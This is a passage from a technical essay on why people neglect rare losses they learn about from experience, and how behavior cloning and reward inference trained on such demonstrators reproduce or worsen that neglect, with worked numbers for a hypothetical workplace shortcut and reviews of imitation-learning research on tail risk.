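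Simple recency predicts the reverse, with the most caution straight after the loss. The participants seem to have believed that losses come in a rhythm, so that another was not due so soon after the last. I expect the effect to be weaker in the shortcut task. A loss with a 15% chance happens about every seven rounds, which is often enough to suggest a rhythm, but a 1-in-500 loss is too rare for that. The young drivers described earlier drove more gently for two months after a severe collision, which looks more like simple recency.

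### A small sample from memory

People who have seen a great deal can still rely on a small sample, because only some of their past experiences come to mind when they choose. de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, list this among five causes of the description–experience gap. Their review is somewhat more credible because it brings together Erev and Hertwig with Craig Fox, who had argued that the gap came mostly from missing information. They cite two competitions to predict how people would behave in repeated choices with feedback, and in both, the winning model assumed that people rely on a small set of past experiences.

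A simple version of this idea is easy to work out for the shortcut task. Suppose that each time the choice comes up, the worker recalls k past shortcuts at random and picks whichever action did better in that sample. If none of the k went wrong, the shortcut gained 1 every time and the worker takes it. If one went wrong, the total is k − 1,000, which is negative for any k below 1,000, so the worker does the check. For samples of that size, then, the worker takes the shortcut exactly when no loss comes to mind. Each recalled shortcut was free of loss with probability 1 − p, so the chance of this is

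P(shortcut) = (1 − p)^k

The table shows the result for the shortcut task. For comparison, it shows the chance that a sample contains no rare event when the event's probability is 10%, as in several laboratory problems.

| Past outcomes recalled (k) | No loss recalled, p = 0.002 | No rare event recalled, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 35% |
| 20 | 96% | 12% |
| 100 | 82% | less than 0.01% |
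| 346 | 50% | practically 0 |

Recalling 20 outcomes instead of five nearly eliminates the neglect of a 10% event but makes almost no difference for a 1-in-500 event. In that case, the worker would do the check more often than not only if they recalled more than about 346 past shortcuts, and probably nobody recalls that many before an ordinary decision at work.

The laboratory results suggest much smaller samples. In Erev's experiment with a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people with feedback took the gamble 65% of the time, which is about what the formula gives for k = 8. In 2004, 72% took the 10% chance of losing 32, which corresponds to k = 3. These figures don't test the model, because some value of k will fit almost any single percentage. But if the model is roughly right, they show that people draw on a handful of outcomes, not hundreds.

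The worker in this model recalls losses without bias, so the recalled loss rate, averaged over many decisions, is exactly 1 in 500. But with k = 5, the worker recalls no losses in about 99% of decisions and ignores the danger. In the other 1%, the worker recalls nearly always one loss in five and badly overestimates the danger.

The model also leaves out things that could make the neglect worse. De Palma and colleagues describe a study in which people who switched back and forth between two options while sampling tended to choose the one that had won more rounds, regardless of the margins. Someone who chooses this way would prefer the shortcut even with a perfect memory, because it beats the check 499 times in 500.

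### Missing information or missing weight?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that explaining the 2004 results did not require a new theory of choice. A sampler might neglect a rare event because it appeared too few times in the sample, because the sampler misjudged how often it appeared, or because the sampler judged this correctly but gave the event too little weight. They thought the first cause explained nearly all of the effect.

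Their clearest example is the choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 73 of them will see only zeros from the first and at least one win from the second. To those 73 people, the choice is between nothing and a possible 3. If they choose the second option, it looks like neglect only to the experimenter, who knows about the 32.

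Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the 2004 data using the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most of the samplers' choices now agreed with prospect theory, at about the same rate as the readers' choices. They then had 46 students at Ben-Gurion University sample the gambles, choose, and estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched the frequencies the students had seen (median correlation 0.97). Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices from these estimates, but only 40% from the true probabilities.

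This shows that missing information explains a large part of the effect, but it is weaker evidence that samplers overweight the rare events they do see. Any theory of weighting predicts that the 73 people in the example would take the 3, so their choices are consistent with prospect theory but don't test its predictions about small probabilities.

#### Giving people all the information

A better test makes sure that samplers see everything. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recruited 121 students in Boston and found, for each student, two gambles that the student valued about equally. One offered a small chance (10% or 20%) of a large prize, and the other offered a large chance of a smaller prize. Some students then chose between written descriptions of the two gambles. Others looked through two virtual boxes of 100 balls, one ball at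 a time, until they had seen every ball, before choosing. Students who read the descriptions chose the gamble with the larger prize 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the balls.

So a gap remained even when everyone had all the information. Barron and Ursino attribute it to people relying on small samples drawn from memory. This is plausible in general but fits this experiment less well, because the students had pencil and paper, and most kept a tally and so didn't need to remember individual balls.

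Another possible cause is how the information directs attention. De Palma and colleagues report that people can choose as samplers do without sampling anything. People who read that a 12-sided die pays $150 on a 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise behaved as prospect theory predicts. When a table listed the payoff for each of the 12 faces separately, so that readers went through ten zeros, their preferences reversed. Experience also presents outcomes one at a time, and nearly all are the common one.

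Wulff and colleagues looked for the remaining gap in 3,681 trials from their collection of experiments, chosen because the frequencies people had seen were within 10% of the true probabilities. Six problems had enough of these trials to analyze separately, and five of them still showed a gap.

However, a gap between readers and samplers does not prove that samplers underweight rare events. If readers treat a 5% chance as 13% and samplers treat it as 8%, the two groups differ but both overweight it. Two experiments tried to measure the samplers' weights directly.

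Aydogan and Gao (2016), in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, first measured how much 89 students in Rotterdam valued different amounts of money. They then offered each student a gamble and a sure amount, chosen so that someone who weighted the probability accurately would be indifferent. A student who preferred the gamble was therefore overweighting the chance of the larger prize. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half learned them by drawing all 20 balls from an urn. Readers tended to overweight a 5% chance of the larger prize, while samplers showed no clear bias at 5% or 10%, so on these figures the samplers were more accurate. Aydogan and Gao conclude that experience weakens the overweighting found in descriptions but does not reverse it.

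Aydogan and Gao also show how a gap between samplers and readers can appear when everyone weights probabilities the same way. Suppose the true probability of a loss is 10%, and half of the samplers see no losses while the other half see a rate of 20%. The weighting function for described losses gives those rates weights of 0 and about 0.26, which average 0.13. Someone who reads the true odds gives the loss a weight of 0.17. An experimenter comparing samplers with readers would conclude that experience lowers the weight, although the only difference is that the samplers saw varying frequencies.

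Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated several causes in one experiment with 198 participants. One group read the odds. Another turned over all 40 cards in a deck, knew it was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards on the screen when choosing. Other groups saw the same 40 cards without the record, or without knowing they had seen the whole deck. A final group saw only 18 of the cards.

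Overall, participants who saw cards made choices consistent with overweighting 9.4 percentage points less often than readers did, close to the average in the meta-analysis. But the only cause that had a significant effect by itself was an 18-card sample with too few rare events. Participants who had seen all the cards generally overweighted small probabilities, much as readers do. There were some signs that taking away the record lowered the weights, so imperfect memory may also contribute.

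These two experiments are the best evidence that people still give rare events enough weight once they have the facts, but both used only prizes, not losses. Participants also gave separate evaluations after sampling rather than making a long series of choices with consequences. Other estimates of samplers' weights conflict. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 14 found overweighting, 12 found underweighting, and three found weaker overweighting than for descriptions.

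#### How sure a sample can make anyone

Even a sample with the right frequencies gives a decision maker less information than a statement of the odds. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, give the example of a manager who can keep an old product that reliably returns $2 million or launch a new one. Of five similar launches, one returned $12 million and four returned nothing. The new product returns more on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 6. A manager who knows the chance is exactly 20% can be certain that it does, but one who has only seen one success in five should still allow a 26% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 6, assuming every rate was equally likely to begin with.

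Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments to separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of experience. People who read a summary of a sample gave small probabilities less weight than people who read exact odds did, and people who drew the sample themselves gave them even less. So both the uncertainty and the experience contributed to the gap.

We can apply the same calculation to a worker who has taken 100 shortcuts without a loss. The shortcut is worthwhile only if losses happen less than once in 1,000 times. If we again assume that every rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the true rate is that low is only about 10%. That assumption is too pessimistic for most jobs, since it treats a 50% accident rate as being as likely as a tiny one. Still, 100 good outcomes are poor evidence that a risk is below 1 in 1,000. A worker who takes the shortcut because of them has too little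 information and is also reading too much into it.

#### Why the answer matters

If Fox and Hadar are right, experienced people who knew the true frequencies would mostly choose well, so the remedy is better data, such as accident records from many workplaces. If people neglect rare events even when they know about them, better data will not be enough. Somebody would have to correct their choices by giving the rare outcome more weight than their behavior implies. That correction would make people too cautious if they had only lacked information, because they overweight rare events once they have the facts.

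I think the evidence favors missing information as the main cause when people sample freely and then choose once. That explanation is less convincing when people choose repeatedly and live with the results, as they usually do at work. In the experiments by Erev and by Yechiam and colleagues, participants could see the exact odds and still moved toward the risky option as uneventful rounds went by, which missing information cannot explain. Barron and Ursino also cite a direct comparison by Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell, who found strong underweighting of rare events in repeated choices but not in free sampling. So a worker who takes the shortcut every day probably needs both remedies.

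### When stated beliefs and choices disagree

Asking people how likely the rare event is doesn't easily distinguish the two kinds of neglect, because their answers are hard to interpret. In their second experiment, Barron and Ursino had 24 students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, and showed them the results of both options. Everyone saw the same sequence, which contained exactly 15 of the large losses. In the second half, the students estimated the chance of a large loss at 27% on average, yet they took the gamble 80% of the time. At 27%, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 per round, more than the certain loss of 3, so they seemed to be choosing against their own beliefs.

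The high rate of gambling doesn't by itself prove underweighting, because people tend to feel that a loss of 20 is less than 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of this effect, someone who gave the loss its correct weight of 0.15 would also take the gamble. It is harder to explain why people who thought the chance was 27% took it so often.

In three experiments with 412 participants, Szollosi and colleagues found that the contradiction mostly disappears when we look at one round at a time. Suppose a participant thinks a large loss has a 5% chance on four rounds out of five and a 90% chance on the other, when it seems due. The average estimate is 22%, which is too high. But gambling is the better choice on the four rounds that seem safe, so a participant who acts on their belief in each round gambles 80% of the time.

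The data are broadly consistent with this account. In the two larger experiments, about 77% of participants gave estimates that rose or fell with the time since the last large loss, as if they were looking for a pattern. Eighty-three percent of participants tended to gamble less on rounds when their estimate was higher. Afterward, they recalled seeing about 15 large losses on average, and the true number was 18, so they still knew roughly how common the losses were. Paying people for accurate estimates brought the estimates down toward the true 15% but did not make people more cautious, and in the largest experiment they gambled more.

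A worker who overestimates the accident rate and skips the check anyway may therefore sincerely believe the estimate but not expect an accident today. Predicting the worker's behavior would require their estimate of the risk of this particular shortcut, which surveys of risk perception seldom measure.

### When one bad outcome has too much influence

Experience can also make people too cautious. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March named the same problem in human learning the "hot stove effect". Someone who gets a bad result from an option stops choosing it, and so never sees the later results that would show the first one was unlucky. An overly good impression is easier to correct, because a person who has been lucky keeps choosing the option and eventually sees it go wrong.

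A worker who loses 1,000 on the third shortcut has seen a loss rate of 1 in 3 and may never take another. In the shortcut task, stopping happens to be the right decision. But if the loss were only 100, the shortcut would gain 0.8 on average, and a worker who gave it up after an early loss would keep missing that gain without knowing it. This hot stove effect depends on people seeing only the results of the option they choose. A worker who has stopped but watches colleagues take the shortcut every day will still see that it usually works. Barron and Ursino showed their students the results of both options for this reason, so the hot stove effect cannot explain the neglect they found.

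The hot stove effect can also produce neglect when the rare event is good. If an option usually disappoints but occasionally pays a large prize, most people will give up on it before they see the prize, and will then behave as if the prize did not exist.

For rare losses, the hot stove effect and reliance on small samples from memory lead to different predictions about long careers. If a single loss puts people off for good, 18% of workers will give up the shortcut within their first 100 attempts and 86% within their first 1,000, leaving only those it has never hurt still taking it. If workers instead recall 100 past shortcuts each time they choose, they will take the shortcut 82% of the time, regardless of experience. The little evidence available does not favor a permanent effect. In the experiment by Yechiam and colleagues, all four students who drew the loss of 200 still preferred the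 risky option afterward, though they had read the odds and could see the results of both options.

Memory can exaggerate a bad outcome too. Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch have found that people remember the best and worst outcomes in a session especially easily, and choose as if these extremes had been more common than they were. The extremes in their experiments typically came up about half the time, so applying the finding to an event as rare as 1 in 500 is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one for a loss 1,000 times as large as the usual gain.

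The effect could be large. Suppose a worker has had one loss in 100 shortcuts and, before each choice, recalls ten of those shortcuts one at a time, possibly with repeats. If every memory is equally likely to be recalled, the loss comes to mind before about 10% of choices. If the loss is ten times as likely to be recalled as any other memory, it comes to mind before about 62% of choices, and the worker does the check more often than not. But this only helps workers who have had a loss, and after 100 shortcuts 82% have not had one.

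## How behavior cloning copies the neglect

Suppose a company records its workers doing the job in the shortcut task so that it can train a machine to do it. Most of the workers have never seen the shortcut go wrong, so most of them take it while being recorded. The recordings show each situation and the worker's choice, but not the many uneventful days that led to that choice. The company then fits a policy, which is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, to the recordings and deploys many copies of it.

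To put numbers on these steps, we can assume that the 82% of workers who have had no loss in 100 shortcuts all take the shortcut, and that the other 18% do the check. This is a simplification, since some people keep taking a risk after it has hurt them. The results are calculations about an invented task, not measurements of real workers.

### What the cloning loss measures

The cloning loss, again, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. If the policy gives the shortcut a probability of 0.82, the loss is 0.20 for a worker who took the shortcut and 1.71 for one who did the check. When a share q of the workers take the shortcut, and the policy gives it a probability of π, the average is

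average loss = −q log π − (1 − q) log(1 − π)

This loss is lowest when π equals q, so training pushes the policy toward the workers' own rate. The table shows the average loss for four policies when q is 0.82, and how many catastrophes each would cause in a million decisions.

| Probability of taking the shortcut | Average cloning loss | Catastrophes per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.78 | 20 |
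| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 0.82 | 0.47 | 1,640 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 1,980 |

The policy that almost always does the check is the safest of the four and has by far the worst score. Outcomes don't appear in the formula, so a shortcut that gained 1 and a shortcut that lost 1,000 count equally as examples of what to do. If the possible loss were a million instead of 1,000 and the workers behaved the same way, training would produce the same policy.

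Imitation learning theory has the same limit in how it defines success. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measure a clone by its regret, which is the expert's average reward minus the clone's. They stress that the expert can follow any policy, good or bad. In the shortcut task, the workers lose 0.82 per decision on average and a perfect clone does too, so its regret is zero.

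### Choosing the likeliest action

The number of catastrophes depends on how a company runs the finished policy. If the policy samples from the probabilities it has learned, it takes 820,000 shortcuts in a million decisions and causes about 1,640 catastrophes. The shortcuts gain 820,000 and the catastrophes lose 1,640,000, for a net loss of 820,000. If the policy always takes the most likely action, it takes the shortcut every time and causes 2,000 catastrophes, for a net loss of a million. Settings in between are common. A parameter called temperature controls how strongly the system favors more likely actions, and with the usual formula, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of shortcuts from 82% to 95%.

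Whether favoring the likeliest action helps depends on what the majority of demonstrators do:

| Workers who take the shortcut | Catastrophes per million, sampling | Catastrophes per million, likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 360 | 0 |
| 45% | 900 | 0 |
| 55% | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 82% | 1,640 | 2,000 |

A cloned policy that always takes the most likely action copies what most of the demonstrators did. It therefore avoids the mistake entirely if only a minority made it, but ignores the careful workers' example if the majority did.

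Developers have a good reason to use low temperatures, because demonstrators make many mistakes that others don't share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict moves in online chess games, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

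Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. A clone's probabilities average those of its demonstrators, and the researchers prove that, in their setting, a clone that samples from this average cannot beat its best demonstrator. But weak players who usually move sensibly tend to make different blunders, so the most likely move is often a good one. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

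The vote did not always help. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest this was the reason.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the same effect with simulated experts. They created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert correct versions of some facts and random errors for the rest, and trained a language model on text generated from the experts' beliefs. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on text from 100 experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

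In the shortcut task, mistakes cannot scatter like this, because there are only two actions and every worker who neglects the loss chooses the same one. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote is then unreliable.

They also describe how a model can outperform its sources when people contribute more data on the subjects they know best. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than a cryptographer to write about law. A company collecting demonstrations might accidentally do the reverse by recording only workers with clean safety records, which leaves out the people who have seen the shortcut go wrong. In the example, those people are the 18% who do the check, and a clone trained on the rest would take the shortcut every time at any temperature.

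Unlike a person, a clone also can't learn from a loss once its training has ended. A worker who loses 1,000 may stop taking the shortcut, but the clone keeps taking it just as often, however many catastrophes follow.

### The accidents in the data

If the company collects 10,000 demonstrations, about 8,200 of them will show the shortcut, and about 16 of those will end in a loss of 1,000. Behavior cloning trains on the demonstrators' actions and not on the outcomes, so it treats those 16 the same as any other example of someone taking the shortcut.

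Yet the 16 accidents contain information that hardly any of the workers had. If the company averaged the recorded results of the 8,200 shortcuts, it would find that the shortcut loses money, unless the data happened to contain eight accidents or fewer, which has about a 2% chance. Pooling the records would therefore correct for most workers' small samples, but behavior cloning pools only the workers' choices, not the results.

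Developers often filter demonstrations before training, most obviously by removing the ones that ended badly. Here that would remove the 16 accidents and leave about 8,184 shortcuts and 1,800 checks. The share of shortcuts would drop from 82.00% to 81.97%, and the clone would cause about 1,639 catastrophes per million decisions instead of 1,640. The filter would also remove the only evidence in the data that the shortcut is dangerous.

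If the company used a stricter filter and kept only the best-scoring half of the demonstrations, all of them would be successful shortcuts, because a successful shortcut gains 1 and a check gains 0. The clone would then have no examples of the check to learn from.

### Errors that the clone adds

A clone can also cause accidents that its demonstrators would have avoided, and most behavior cloning theory is about these. They need different remedies from accidents caused by copied neglect, so it matters which problem a company has.

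Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a clone can lose through lack of data. For a task with |S| possible situations and H steps, they showed that a clone trained on N demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation falls short of that expert by at most about

|S| H² / N

leaving out constant factors. If the expert sometimes varies, the bound grows by a factor of log N. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case without knowing more about the task, even if it can question the expert during training.

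The shortfall comes from situations missing from the data. Where the clone has seen the expert act, it can copy how often the expert chose each action. Elsewhere it has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead to even less familiar situations, which is where the H² comes from. Suppose a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. It loses about 4.9 steps' worth of reward on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as much.

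The shortcut task has one situation and one step, so this kind of error almost disappears. With 10,000 demonstrations, the clone's shortcut rate will nearly always be between 81% and 83%. Another million demonstrations would bring it closer to 82% without changing the catastrophe rate. More data reduces the clone's own errors, so it copies the workers' neglect more exactly.

A clone can cause catastrophes at the same rate even when the workers don't neglect the risk. Suppose the shortcut is dangerous only on the 18% of days when the machine is hot, and experienced workers can feel the heat and do the check on exactly those days. They cause no catastrophes. If the recording doesn't include the temperature, the clone learns only to take the shortcut 82% of the time, on hot and cold days alike. If the shortcut's average risk across all days is still 1 in 500, the clone causes 1,640 catastrophes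 per million decisions. The recorded choices are the same as before, but here the company could solve the problem by measuring the temperature and including it in the clone's training data and inputs.

#### Newer results on data and long tasks

Foster and colleagues later showed that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss has a shortfall that grows with H instead of H² if the expert's actions involve no randomness and follow the same rule at every step. The H² growth remains when the expert can use a separate rule at each step. When the researchers trained clones to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

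Experts who vary their actions in the same situation are harder to copy. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes the current bounds on the error, which fall in proportion to 1/n for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and 1/√n for one who varies, where n is the number of demonstrations. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data for the consistent expert and 100 times as much for the one who varies. Human demonstrators, like the workers who split 82 to 18, usually vary.

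Physical movement is also difficult to clone, because a robot's actions vary continuously and small errors can grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and co-authors that in some such tasks, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever learning procedure the designer uses. The paper instead studies remedies that change how the robot carries out its actions and how people collect the data. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey that a clone can predict the recorded actions accurately and still fail when it acts for itself.

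### Close to the expert but far more dangerous

Even a very accurate clone can be much more dangerous than its expert. Theorists often measure the distance between two policies by their total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose an expert causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, and a clone is within 0.01 total variation of that expert. The clone's catastrophe rate can then be as high as

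0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

or slightly more than 1%. That is 10,000 times the expert's rate. A clone like this could behave exactly as the expert does in 99 runs out of 100 and crash in the other one.

Such a guarantee limits the absolute difference between the two rates, however small the expert's rate is. This works well for ordinary performance, since a clone that succeeds 89% of the time is nearly as good as an expert who succeeds 90% of the time. But to ensure that the clone causes at most twice as many catastrophes as the expert, the total variation would have to be 0.000001 or less. Rajaraman and colleagues' clone chooses wrongly at a rate of roughly |S|/N, so with 1,000 possible situations, even a one-step task would need about a billion demonstrations to reach that level.

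A test with no crashes doesn't rule out a crash rate of 1%. A clone that crashes on average once in 100 runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a crash.

Under a relative guarantee, the rarer a catastrophe is for the expert, the rarer it must be for the clone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a result of this kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). They argue that an increase in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than an increase from 1 in a billion to 1%. People tend to keep devastating events very rare, so an event that hardly ever happens under human control may be one they have strong reasons to prevent.

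The imitator starts with a large set of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and updates the probability of each hypothesis as it watches. Before each step, it selects the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the plausible hypotheses put the chance of an action between 11% and 44%, the imitator takes that action only 11% of the time. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

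Cohen and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 requests, and none of the clients left.

The main theorem says that if an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. It applies even if the environment never resets, so it covers a driver with only one car to crash. The bound is very loose, however. In simplified form, for an event with probability p under the demonstrator, it is roughly

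C / (log(1/p))³

where C grows with the number of steps and actions. Consider a single choice between two actions, where the imitator begins by giving the true hypothesis a probability of one half and dismisses hypotheses with less than about 1% of the weight of the better ones. C is then about 120 million, and the bound drops below 100% only when p is less than about 1 in 10²¹⁴. The theorem therefore shows that rare events stay rare in the limit, but gives no useful accident rate for a real system. Cohen and colleagues say that a better rate may be possible. They also assume that one of the imitator's hypotheses is exactly right, which they admit is unrealistic in many settings.

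Even a perfect version of this guarantee would not help in the shortcut task. The workers cause 1,640 catastrophes per million decisions, so an imitator that matched their rate exactly would too. Asking for help would not change this, because the imitator asks when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, not when it is unsure what is safe. After enough observations, it would be confident that the workers take the shortcut 82% of the time, and would stop asking. The argument that people keep devastating events rare is also weakest here, since people who learn from experience may leave a danger in place because it has not yet hurt them.

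### Tail risk in imitators

To compare two systems' rare disasters, researchers need a measure that an average doesn't hide. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst given share of cases. If Z is the cost of a run and α is the share of cases to set aside as good enough, then

CVaR = minimum over ν of [ν + E(max(Z − ν, 0)) / (1 − α)]

The best value of ν is the threshold at which the worst cases begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which those cases exceed it. In the shortcut task, a good outcome has a loss of −1 and a bad one has a loss of 999. The average loss is 1 over all cases, 19 over the worst 10%, and 199 over the worst 1%. The check has a loss of 0 on all three measures, so the shortcut looks worse the more we focus on the worst cases.

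#### RAIL

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) was an early study that used CVaR to test whether imitators have worse disasters than their experts. It examined GAIL, an imitation method that trains two neural networks together. One controls the agent, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. Training rewards the agent for behavior that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

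They tested GAIL on five simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. They calculated the CVaR for the worst 10% of 50 runs per system. The table reverses the sign of the costs to show them as rewards, so higher numbers are better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
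| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the expert's in four of the five tasks, all but Walker. Part of the difference may reflect generally weaker performance, since worse average performance also worsens the CVaR. In Reacher, GAIL's costs had no heavy tail, but its CVaR was still about twice as bad as the expert's. The evidence for heavier tails is clearer in Hopper and Humanoid, where Santara and colleagues plotted the costs of 250 runs and found more very bad runs for GAIL than for the expert.

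The experts were computer policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the bad runs were the imitator's own errors. The experiment did not test whether imitators inherit human neglect.

RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning) adds CVaR to the quantity that GAIL minimizes. Its worst runs were better than GAIL's in all five tasks and better than the expert's in three. The results are encouraging, but each figure is an average over only five runs, the worst 10% of 50.

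RAIL would probably not correct the workers' neglect, because during training it uses the discriminator's output to penalize runs that look unlike the expert's behavior. In the shortcut task, taking the shortcut looks like the workers' behavior, so the training would not discourage it.

Replacing the discriminator's scores with real losses would remove that problem, but small samples would still be misleading. The shortcut's true CVaR is 19. A sample of 50 shortcuts has a 90% chance of containing no loss, and the estimate is then −1, which makes the shortcut look better than the check even in its worst cases. If the sample contains one loss, the estimate is 199. A system that estimates its tail risk this way would have the same problem as a worker who judges the shortcut by the last 50 attempts.

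#### Work since 2025

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that earlier methods, including RAIL, capture too little of the expert's attitude to risk because they consider only the average total reward and one value of CVaR. They propose matching the whole distribution of total rewards. Their version of behavior cloning also lets the policy use the reward collected so far, because people may act differently after a good or bad run. For example, a worker may take the shortcut until the first loss and then give it up. Ordinary cloning, which usually uses only the current situation, would blend the worker's behavior before and after the loss.

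They tested this on 50 small, randomly generated tasks with simulated experts. After 10,000 demonstrations, the new method's distribution of rewards differed from the expert's by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.068 for ordinary cloning. When the experts ignored past rewards, ordinary cloning did slightly better.

This method copies an expert's attitude to risk more faithfully. That is an improvement when the expert is cautious, but a neglectful expert's attitude needs correcting. The method's accuracy also guarantees little about very rare events. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the distributions differ by ε, their CVaRs over the worst share α of cases differ by at most ε/α. For the worst 1 in 1,000 cases, a difference of 0.005 allows an error of 5, the entire range of possible rewards in these five-step tasks.

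A designer can specify the danger directly instead of inferring it from the expert. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) did this for a simulated drone in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*. The expert flew in a circle that just touched the edge of a forbidden area, and clones trained without a safety penalty entered the area. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan then added a penalty to the imitation loss that applies whenever the CVaR of the drone's next position, allowing for disturbances such as wind, crosses the boundary. The drone trained with this penalty followed the expert over most of the circle and turned inward near the boundary.

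This approach could correct neglect as well as the clone's own errors, because the penalty doesn't depend on how the expert behaves. But somebody has to know where the danger is and how large the disturbances might be. In the experiment, the researchers set that size by hand. By their formula, reducing the accepted risk from 10% to 0.1% also makes the safety margin ten times as wide. For a risk of one in a million, the drone might have to stay so far from the boundary that it could no longer do its job.

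A system can also learn about the danger from recorded outcomes. *RAMAC* (2025) presents a method that starts with behavior cloning, then uses rewards to improve the policy's conditional value at risk (CVaR), its average return in the worst cases. In a toy problem, the data contained a cluster of safe actions and a ring of actions that had a higher average reward but occasionally went badly wrong. Cloning alone reproduced both. The CVaR updates moved the policy toward the safe cluster once the method had estimated the tail risk correctly. That estimate can require many demonstrations. In the shortcut task, 10,000 demonstrations would include about 16 accidents, but a set of 100 would have an 85% chance of including none.

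## What reward inference concludes from a demonstrator who neglects rare events

The company could instead use the same recordings for reward inference, which means estimating how much the workers value each outcome and then training the machine on those values. This should help in situations that nobody demonstrated. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and AI, describes a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. An imitator failed completely, while a system trained on an inferred reward found a new way to crawl. The survey also reports that Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%.

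In the shortcut task, standard reward inference infers that the workers hardly mind the catastrophe. A system trained on that inference can do more damage than one trained to copy the workers' behavior.

### The inferred cost of the catastrophe

The usual model of how people choose treats them as noisily rational: they tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip. For two actions, it gives

log(P(shortcut) / P(check)) = b × (EV(shortcut) − EV(check))

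The left side is the log-odds of the shortcut, and b has the same role as β in the formula for raters. At b = 0, people choose at random, and when b is large, they pick the better option almost every time.

Suppose the company knows that the shortcut gains 1, that the check is worth 0, and that the catastrophe has a probability of 0.002. It wants to find C, the cost that the workers attach to the catastrophe. The unrounded share of workers who take the shortcut is 81.86%, which has log-odds of 1.507, so

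1 − 0.002C = 1.507 / b

The answer depends on the b that the company assumes.

| Assumed b | Inferred cost of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | −253 (a gain) |
| 1.507 | 0 |
| 2 | 123 |
| 5 | 349 |
| 10 | 425 |
| Extremely large | just under 500 |

No value of b produces the true cost of 1,000. Under this model, anyone who takes the shortcut more than half the time must think it better than the check, and the shortcut is better only if the catastrophe costs less than 500.

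The absurd-looking result for b = 1 follows from the formula. At that level of reliability, someone who ignored the catastrophe would take the shortcut only 73% of the time. The workers take it more often, and the model can fit their higher rate only by assigning the catastrophe a positive reward.

As with cloning, more recordings would not correct the error, and fitting each worker separately would make it worse. If a worker takes the shortcut in every recording, the best-fitting cost for any fixed b is an infinitely large gain, unless the company sets a limit in advance.

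### Acting on the wrong cost

With b = 2, the company trains a system that treats the catastrophe as a loss of 123. The system takes the shortcut every time and causes 2,000 catastrophes per million decisions, compared with 1,640 for a clone that samples its actions.

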